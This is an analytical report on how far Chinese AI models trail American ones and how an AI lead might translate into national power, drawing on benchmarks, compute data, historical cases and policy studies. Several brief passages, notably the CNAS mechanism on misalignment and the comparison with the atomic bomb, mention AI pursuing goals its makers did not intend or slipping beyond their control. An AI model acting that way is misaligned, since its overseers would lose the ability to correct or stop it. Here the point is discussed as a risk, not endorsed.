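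Even the 56 figure is hard to interpret. Both models can answer many everyday questions well, so users choose between those answers by taste. A model that could do much harder work would score only slightly higher for it.

Epoch's scale is just as arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI's staff chose to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Kimi K3 scores five points below Claude Fable 5, the best American model of that summer. That gap is a quarter of what the frontier gained between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, although it sounds like a near tie when expressed as a difference of about 3 percent.

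Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also measures the gap as a percentage, and put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it had fallen to about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The comparison apparently draws on LiveBench, a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong, so a percentage has a clearer meaning than on Arena. It can still mislead near the top of the scale. If one model gets 95 percent right and another gets 92, the gap is about 3 percent, but the second model makes 60 percent more mistakes.

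### The choice of tests

Estimates of the gap in months depend on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. Epoch's index gave the same lag as above, 4.4 to 5.3 months. The index from Artificial Analysis, another testing company, gave a lag of only about a month and a half. More than half of that index's weight is on coding and on work as an agent, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in steps, and Moonshot's models are strong in both areas. The blogger regards this index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right.

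Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Of the 35, 24 covered images or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents.

The gap is widest in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

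The testers turned off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Ordinary users might therefore notice a much smaller gap. But a government with privileged access to an American model could use the model's full ability, so testing without safeguards is the right way to compare national power.

Results on paid work can also differ greatly from the leaderboards. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of tax work, in which an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95 percent on the marking criteria. Among models available in the autumn of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8 percent of the time. The best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6 percent of the time, and Kimi K3 never passed. The test covers only one profession, and some American models did little better than the Chinese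 ones, so it would be rash to treat the ratio between these scores as the ratio between the two countries. But the results make it hard to believe that the gap has closed in everything.

### What a month is worth

A seven-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. In early 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

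If one country is *L* months behind and task length doubles every *D* months, the leader's models can handle tasks 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as long. At the old doubling time of seven months, a seven-month lag meant a factor of two. At the new doubling time of 3.6 months, it means a factor of 2<sup>7/3.6</sup>, or almost four, so when the leader's models can handle a 24-hour task, the follower's can handle one of about six hours. Even the summer's five-month lag would mean a factor of 2.6, so a country can shorten its lag and still fall further behind in what its models can do.

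Those factors depend on the assumptions that both countries' models improve at the same rate and that software tasks are a fair guide to other work. The second assumption is weaker, because the gap varied so much between coding, hacking and tax.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

The figures so far compare models that outside testers could use, but American companies sometimes have better ones internally. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates that it would have scored about 161 on Epoch's index. The first public model to score that high was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April, so on this estimate the best American model was two months ahead of the best public one.

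Counting the hidden model does not change Kimi K3's measured lag, which runs from when the Americans first had a model as good as Kimi K3, because Mythos Preview was well above that level. It does affect the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach the present American frontier. Extending the overall Chinese trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and more than 12 after Anthropic's staff got it. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the fastest-improving Chinese developers, point to late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement.

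A backward-looking gap of five months and a forward-looking gap of nine to twelve months can both be correct. The forward-looking figure is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is the better guide to how long a leader could use an advantage before its rival matched it. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so the hidden part of the lead could be smaller than Anthropic's example suggests.

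### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

The newest estimates point in opposite directions. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 percent came after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In the same China Daily report, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and that the gap had since narrowed to two or three months. The earlier gap he described is hard to reconcile with Epoch's record, in which the lag since 2023 never exceeded fourteen months. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, was more cautious, calling the two countries' models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but seeing weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

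By late November the news was worse for China. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. They also said that Moonshot might need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost access to computing power abroad. A longer interval tends to increase the lag, because a country's best model doesn't improve until a better one is released. However, other Chinese developers could release better models in the meantime, and Z.ai had just released a smaller model that it said could match much larger ones.

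The nine-month figure is a warning about the future, and the 3 percent figure comes from test results after one successful release. Neither replaces the summer comparison on Epoch's index, but together they suggest that the lag could widen again.

The size of the American lead also depends partly on what American companies allow. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that some Chinese capability comes from American models and chips, so a count of months cannot show how far China would get on its own.

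### Computing power

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* uses the most familiar figures for compute, the chips and data centres that run AI. These date from May 2025 and put the United States at about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China at 15 percent. A more recent count, Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, uses Epoch's data through 2025 and puts the shares at 77.6 and 10.8 percent, a ratio of about seven to one. It covers only the 482 of 786 clusters in the data whose location and performance are known, so the true Chinese share is higher if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones.

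That count assigns each cluster to the country where it is located. Counting by owner, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, since other American companies also own compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, based on Epoch's ownership data and measured in gigawatts of electrical power.

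The two Chinese figures may agree only by coincidence, because gigawatts measure how much power chips use rather than how much computing they do. If Chinese-owned chips did half as many calculations per watt as everyone else's, 11 percent of the power would yield only about 6 percent of the computing. This difference matters more now that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* bases that ranking on the chips' rated speed and warns that it may not reflect performance in real use.

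Counting chips by user would change the results again. Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries, a practice that a US rule restricted in November 2026. The Business Times mentions a report that a company in Malaysia ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Counts by location assign those chips to Malaysia, and counts by owner assign them to the buyer, even if Alibaba was using them.

Specialist AI developers also have only a minority of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. Chinese developers have much less. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

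The United States can lead by seven to one in chips and by only five months in models because capability depends on much more than the size of a training run. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used over a hundred times as much computation to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, yet the two models score within a point of each other.

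Chips also matter after training, because they determine how many copies of a model can run at once and how fast. If two countries had identical models, the one with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many copies. Comparisons of each country's best models leave out this part of the American lead, which may be the larger part.

### Money, research and people

Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, according to AI Index data reported by Caixin Global. This ratio overstates the difference in total spending because the Chinese state also invests. Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023, but that is an average of less than $8 billion a year, far too little to close the gap.

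Chinese developers also get more from their money, so the 23-to-1 ratio in investment overstates the gap in AI. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

In research, the United States leads in top models, and China leads in publications and citations. The AI Index lists 50 top models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Segal's figures for the year before were 40 and 15, so China is catching up on this count. China's share of the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024. China also receives more patents, but the United States has more of the influential ones. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still needs more breakthroughs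 of its own instead of improvements on existing approaches.

The United States has long made up for part of this by importing researchers. Segal writes that the country attracts the most talented ones, while China trains close to half of the world's top tier. According to the AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. It fell by 80 percent in 2025 alone, which implies that it had already roughly halved by 2024. Most of the researchers who came earlier are still there, so any effect on the American lead would take time to appear.

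### Electricity and everyday use

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and uses very little of it for AI. AI data centres worldwide have a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, according to the AI Index. If China has 11 percent of that capacity and the United States has 70 percent, AI data centres running at full power would use about 0.3 percent of China's electricity and about 4 percent of America's. These are rough estimates that combine figures from different sources, but the gap is large enough that some error would not close it. Power limits AI expansion more in the United States than in China, where the scarce input is advanced chips.

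Figures on use are the hardest to compare. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days in September and October 2026, handling about 85 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model from Z.ai came third. But OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, and the count leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The ranking shows that Chinese models are popular with developers around the world, but it is weak evidence of how much either country's own economy uses AI.

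*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that China is most likely to dominate in AI applications. It says China already builds solar power, high-speed rail and advanced factories faster than the United States, and that its government can more easily override objections about lost jobs or intellectual property. Those examples concern other technologies, however. The closest thing to direct evidence is China's lead in installing industrial robots, but many of those robots repeat fixed movements without advanced AI.

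## How does a lead in AI become national power?

A better model makes a country richer or stronger only once people put it to use, and scholars disagree about which uses matter most. Some think power goes to the country whose companies dominate the newest industries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks it goes to the country that spreads a new technology through its whole economy, even if someone else invented it. A lead of several months in models and a sevenfold lead in chips matter a great deal if the first group is right, but if Ding is right, they matter much less than how many ordinary businesses use AI well. That is also the hardest part of the comparison to measure.

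### New industries or widespread use

George Modelski and William Thompson gave the fullest version of the leading-sector account in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton spinning did in the 1780s. The country that pioneers it has a near-monopoly for a few decades. Its companies earn unusually large profits, which help pay for armed forces that can operate anywhere in the world. The advantage fades as other countries copy the industry. Modelski and Thompson matched each world power to two bursts of innovation. Britain had cotton and iron and then, after the defeat of Napoleon, railways. The United States had steel, chemicals and electricity, and later cars, aircraft and electronics.

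Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work best alongside other inventions. Their benefits take decades to appear, because businesses have to rebuild factories and retrain staff, but then appear in many industries at once. The country that adopts such a technology fastest benefits most. To adopt it quickly, a country needs what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

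A technology that slightly improves many industries can add more to national output than one that transforms a single small industry. In a hypothetical economy, if a new industry makes up 3 percent of output and doubles its output per worker, national output rises by about 3 percent. A technology that makes workers only 10 percent more productive, but in industries that cover 60 percent of the economy, adds 6 percent.

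### Three industrial revolutions

Ding told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that he studied history for lessons about AI and found that the evidence contradicted the standard account. His first case is Britain in the first industrial revolution. Machinery spread widely there because trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, while mechanics' institutes taught engineering at night. But Britain also dominated cotton, so this case fits either account.

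How widely a country uses a technology is a more useful guide to its power than whether it leads the industry that produces it. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the world's best chemical industry, and by 1914 it made almost nine-tenths of all synthetic dyes. Yet the United States, rather than Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. Jeffrey Ding credits machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable, and which spread through one American industry after another. American companies also applied basic chemical processes more widely than German ones did.

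In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and several other new industries, and the leading-sector account implied that it would overtake the United States. It didn't, and computers spread further and faster through the American economy, where productivity surged in the 1990s. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of Ding's book by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen single out Japan as strong evidence for Ding because the leading-sector account's prediction failed.

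Another reviewer, David Kang, offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. Japan had about half the American population (Kang says a third, but Ding's figure is right), so it would have needed twice the American income per head to match the American economy. China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of the American income per head.

Ding replies that a large economy must also be efficient to give a country power, because a large, poor country has to spend much of its output on the welfare and policing of its own population. He favours a measure by the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. At Kang's break-even point, China would match America's GDP with a quarter of its GDP per head, so it would score 1 × 0.25, or a quarter of the American level. Ding puts China's GDP today at about 65 percent of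 America's, which makes its GDP per head about 16 percent of America's and its score 0.65 × 0.16, or about a tenth.

That score of a tenth is based on market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is already about 1.3 times as large as America's, and its score rises to around 0.4. The adjusted figure better reflects what a country can pay its own soldiers and engineers, though market rates are a better guide to what it can buy abroad. Kang's point about population still partly holds, and Japan's failure to catch up is weaker evidence about China than Ding suggests.

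Daniel Drezner, who reviewed Ding's book, finds the history persuasive but doubts that anyone can use it. He argues that general-purpose technologies are hard to identify except in hindsight, and that their benefits arrive so late that a power transition would be under way decades before any government noticed. Ding answers that researchers can estimate how general a technology is early on, for example by counting how many different classes of patent mention it. He is less apologetic about the delay, and says that turning his findings into policy is the policymakers' job.

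### What each account predicts

When the leading-sector account is applied to AI, the result depends on the measure. Research spending, scientific papers and patents show China rising fast, while the best models and the chips that run them show a wide American lead. The account does not establish which industry is the leading one. Drezner notes the same problem in the wider debate, where some writers expect green technology to decide the contest and others expect semiconductors to do so.

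Ding concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China because it had a broader base of software engineers, its businesses used more digital technology, and AI skills were spread more widely through its economy. He thinks Washington draws the wrong lesson from this advantage by concentrating on stopping breakthroughs from leaking to China while discouraging the Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers. In Good Authority's December 2025 interview, *Who will win the AI race?*, he still argued that implementation matters more than innovation.

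Beijing's policy now looks more like Ding's advice than Washington's does. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at nearly all mental work. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the same contrast in spending. The United States is relying on frontier models for growth and investing in them at historic levels, while China is making narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer products.

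A policy to promote the diffusion of AI can still fail to achieve it. China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027, and a factory can meet that kind of target by buying a system that its workers seldom use. Victor Seow, the historian among Ding's reviewers, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, and whose figures they use. That is a serious question in China, where officials' careers depend on meeting targets.

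### When a technology can install itself

In all of Ding's cases, the bottleneck is the time it takes to train people. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. Unlike a steam engine, a capable AI agent can teach people to use it, and it can also write the software that connects it to a company's records. If AI does drive its own spread, a shortage of engineers would hold a country back less than it used to, and a shortage of chips would hold it back more.

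*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the boldest version of this argument. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Once robots do physical work too, he thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If the American economy, about a quarter of the world's, grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world's grew by 3 percent, its size relative to the rest would double every three years. After ten years, it would make up about three-quarters of the world economy.

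Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explores how a country might become dominant through growth, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this. RAND, the American research organisation, calls an early AGI lead that turns into lasting dominance a "decisive economic advantage". This happens when AI capability, use in the real economy and reinvestment reinforce one another, so the lead keeps growing.

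RAND's loop includes use in the real economy, so even here a country cannot get rich from a model that stays in the laboratory. The loop also depends on physical things that take years to build. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models AI capacity as a chain of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, in which a country with plenty of chips still stalls if it cannot power or cool them. AI has not yet made any economy grow at anything like 30 percent a year. Ding's timescale of decades may well be too long for a technology that spreads as software, but growth of 30 percent a year would also require factories and power stations, which cannot be copied like software.

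### Five ways AGI could change the balance

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is built and examines how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. It argues that the country that built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because the system would still have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that needs $60 of computing to do an hour of engineering would save money where an engineer costs $100 an hour, but not where one costs $30. The same model would add more to a high-wage economy than to a low-wage one, at least until computing got cheaper.

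CNAS names five mechanisms. The first is faster growth and greater productive capacity. Most of the arguments about diffusion and runaway growth concern this mechanism.

The second way is through influence over the world's information. If people in most countries rely on one country's models for answers, the tendencies and omissions of those models will affect what they read about politics and history. It is hard to say how much power this would bring. American companies have run the largest social networks for twenty years, yet many of their users dislike American foreign policy. A government that objects to a foreign service can also block it, as China does, or adapt an open-weight model for its own use.

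The third mechanism is new military capability. Aschenbrenner imagines hacking that cripples an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones and weapons that nobody has thought of yet. History gives less reason to expect armies to turn inventions into victories quickly. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, point to the German Blitzkrieg, a new way of using motor vehicles and radios. France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, but its army was not organised to use them in that way, so Ding's distinction between having a technology and absorbing it holds for armed forces too. Cyberattack may be the exception, because a government can use a new hacking tool without retraining an army.

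The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI pursues goals its makers did not intend or they can no longer stop it. This would reduce a country's power, and the leading country might well face it first. A government that rushed AI into its armed forces to exploit a short lead would be especially exposed.

The fifth mechanism is political. If many people lose work to AI, a government might have to spend heavily on supporting them, leaving less for allies and armed forces. Gilpin thought this kind of trade-off gradually weakened hegemons. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which jobs AI threatens, and that most people seem optimistic about AI overall although many fear for their own jobs. CNAS wants the US government to build programmes that reduce the harm from job losses at home and abroad.

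### Population, productivity and political capacity

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) starts from the sources of national power, whereas the CNAS list starts from what AGI can do. In power transition theory, which Organski founded, a country's power comes from its population, economic productivity and political capacity (roughly, the government's ability to raise resources from society and use them). The paper argues that AI affects all three and so can change how fast countries rise and decline, whereas other scholars tend to treat AI as one more weapon or industry.

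A simple example treats national power as population times productivity times political capacity. A leader with a population of 1, productivity of 4 and capacity of 1 scores 4, the same as a rival with a population of 4 and productivity and capacity of 1. If AI doubles productivity in both countries, they stay level at 8. If it doubles the leader's productivity but raises the rival's by half, the leader is ahead by 8 to 6. The balance shifts when one country gains proportionally more from AI than the other, which depends on how they use it at least as much as on who has the better model.

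AI that does people's work makes a large working population less of an advantage. That should hurt China, but China's workforce is also shrinking, so it has more to gain from replacing workers. AI could also strengthen or weaken political capacity. Tax officials might use it to find more of what people owe, but if income shifts from wages to the profits of a few companies, governments may find it harder to tax, because companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move. CSET adds that authoritarian states already collect huge amounts of data on their citizens, which might become an advantage when algorithms need data. The 2026 paper's argument is conceptual and does not estimate the size of these effects. Without estimates, nobody can say which country they favour.

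### The atomic monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States once had a far larger lead in a revolutionary technology than it has in AI. It tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

American officials disagreed about how long the United States would remain the only country with the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* records that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviets to need twenty years. The scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant said three or four, and they were right. Groves concluded that the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. Bush feared that trying to keep it secret would drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts and might end in a catastrophic war.

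James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. In September 1945 he went to a conference of foreign ministers in London with what Secretary of War Henry Stimson called "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". According to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The Soviets conceded little, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

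Stimson had instead proposed going straight to Moscow and offering to stop work on bombs if the Soviets did the same, because he thought that negotiating with the weapon on display would only deepen their distrust. The cabinet was unenthusiastic, and in polls about 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. President Truman chose Bush's plan, which proceeded in stages through the United Nations, the route Stimson had warned against. The talks failed, though nobody can know whether Stimson's plan would have done better.

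The historian Turchetti writes that Washington kept using the bomb, and the knowledge behind it, as a diplomatic tool until the Soviet test in 1949. The results were poor, as the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin during those years. The United States broke the blockade with cargo planes.

The American nuclear monopoly did have some value. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The bomb also made it easier for the United States to promise to defend Western Europe after sending most of its army home. It may even have deterred a Soviet attack, but that is impossible to establish without knowing whether Stalin ever intended one.

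The atomic bomb was useful for preventing the worst outcomes but nearly useless for getting a better deal on smaller matters, for several reasons. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, none of them assembled. The Soviet army already occupied the territory in dispute. And hardly anyone could believe that Washington would destroy Soviet cities over the government of Romania, so a Soviet leader who kept his nerve could ignore the threat.

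### Where the comparison breaks down

AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead either more or less valuable than the American nuclear monopoly was after 1945. The most important difference is that AI has far more uses. The monopoly did not make American factories more productive, whereas a lead in AI could raise output even if the government never threatened anyone. A government can also use AI against a rival in limited ways, such as reading its messages or withholding a service, and threats to do so are easier to believe than threats of nuclear attack. On these grounds, an AI lead could bring more power than the nuclear monopoly did.

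Other differences from the atomic bomb make an AI lead harder to exploit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet test, and that nothing comparable would reveal the first superintelligent AI. Even with that evidence, some senior Americans did not want to believe that their monopoly was over. If neither government can tell who is ahead or by how much, the leader will find it hard to bargain with its lead. The paper also cites Ding on how slowly broad technologies take effect, whereas the bomb's effects were obvious the day it fell. An AI system might also have goals that diverge from its owner's, a risk that nuclear weapons did not pose.

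The size of the lead also matters. An American lead of five to nine months is much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949, which achieved little, and China already has good models, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in those years. Anyone who expects a short lead in AI to force political concessions from Beijing therefore has to assume that AI is far more versatile than the bomb. It probably is, but mostly in its economic uses, which take time.

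### Who commands the lead?

Truman could decide what to do with the atomic bomb because the government owned it. Companies such as DuPont ran some of the plants, but the government owned both the plants and the plutonium. By contrast, the government owns very little in AI. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024, about 33 times as much.

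Measures of national power tend to overlook whether a government can direct the AI capacity in its country. Clancy and Naugle propose to measure a country's AI power by its total computing capacity and its number of frontier models, which they compare with an air force's aircraft. But an air force commands its aircraft, while their measure counts a data centre in Virginia as American power whether or not the American government can decide what runs there.

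A government without its own lab can try to buy what it needs, but it has the most influence over suppliers when it is their main customer, as it is for fighter jets. AI companies earn most of their money from other customers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, which is small compared with the private investment in Segal's figures. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) expects commercial incentives to strongly influence which capabilities companies develop and where those capabilities spread. These incentives may serve the national interest, for example by pushing American AI into foreign markets, but that isn't guaranteed.

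The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require companies to put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear whether the act could force a company to build a model against its will or remove limits it has placed on one. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A seized AI company would also be less useful to the government than a seized steel mill if its researchers resigned.

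The best recent test is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Segal reads as an attempt to punish Anthropic and frighten other companies. The government could easily hurt Anthropic, but it also relied on the company. The American armed forces were using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran at the time.

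The dispute suggests that competition between companies matters a great deal, though one case cannot establish a rule. A government with three or four suppliers of similar quality can drop one that refuses its terms. If a single company pulls well ahead of the others, the country's lead over its rivals grows, but it also becomes easier for the company to refuse the government's terms. The government also has to know what to ask for, and Segal points out that the labs understand their technology better than the regulators do. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees money and physical limits as the only constraints on either. That assessment, made in June 2026, may prove too bleak, because in a war or a grave emergency Congress and the courts would probably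 allow a president far more control than they do in peacetime.

China's government has fewer such problems. It moves technology from companies to the armed forces under its policy of military-civil fusion. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, even though companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's, and he counts the stable relationship between the two as a Chinese advantage.

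However, the Party's control over technology companies can also scare off investors, as it did after regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group's share sale in 2020, days before it was due, and began a long campaign against the technology industry. Beijing has since tried to reassure investors. The Wire China reports that a law of April 2025 promised private businesses stronger protection, and that there has been no sign of a large state project, like the Manhattan Project, to build AGI. China's leaders seem to have decided, for now, that companies will develop AI faster if officials interfere less. Some of those companies, including DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights, after which the Party has no more control than anyone else over who runs the models.

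## Will the lead last, or will the technology spread to rivals?

Gilpin thought that a hegemon's technology reaches its rivals sooner or later, and AI spreads faster than most of his examples. Britain led in cotton machinery for decades, but Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. AI can also help develop its own successors, though, so the leader might pull away faster than others can copy it. Leading is also expensive, and the United States might not be able to keep paying for it.

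### How AI gets from one country to another

The technology spreads most easily through published research. Nearly every large language model, Chinese or American, is based on the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. American companies now publish much less about their best models, but rivals can still learn from a finished product which approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model does better at mathematics and programming if it reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its training method secret, but DeepSeek developed its own, released a comparable model four months after o1, and published the method.

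Publishing a model's weights gives away more than publishing a paper, because anyone can download the finished model and retrain it. In 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese military used Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to build a tool for military intelligence. Since then American companies have mostly kept their best models closed, while several Chinese companies publish theirs. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about 151 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with about 141 for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Open weights probably now spread Chinese AI around the world more than they spread American AI to China.

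A third channel is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than discovering the answers. If a model in training solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, its developer pays for about 200 attempts to get one good solution to learn from, while a rival with access to the finished model might pay for one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. But distillation rarely produces a model much better than the original, and the original's owner can limit it by closing accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or keeping its best model off the market.

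Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who knew Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, left for America in 1789 and helped to start its cotton industry. The United States made a worse mistake in 1955 when it sent the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China because it suspected him of communism. He went on to lead China's missile programme. In AI, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in 2025.

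A rival that steals a leading model's weights can close the gap overnight. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and could be sent in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. But the thief still needs chips to run the model, and will find it hard to build the next one without the training data and methods.

Except for hiring, these channels mostly pass on what the leader has already done, so they can keep a follower close behind but won't put it in front. They may also explain why the lag has stayed within a fairly narrow range. Suppose the leader gains *g* points a month and the follower closes a quarter of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles at 4*g*, because a quarter of that is *g* and both sides then gain equally. This puts the follower four months behind. If the leader doubles its speed, the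 gap in capability doubles, but the lag is still four months.

### The open-weight lag

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured for Epoch AI how far open-weight models trail the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average time between the two dates was four months, compared with three in Epoch's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

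That is weak evidence of a widening gap. The new figure covers only five months, so one late release could move it by weeks.

The four-month estimate is also generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required its main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. They put the average gap at 8 points on Epoch's index, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. They add that the true gap is probably larger, because closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. Six months is the better figure to compare with the lags between American and Chinese models, which also come from the main scores.

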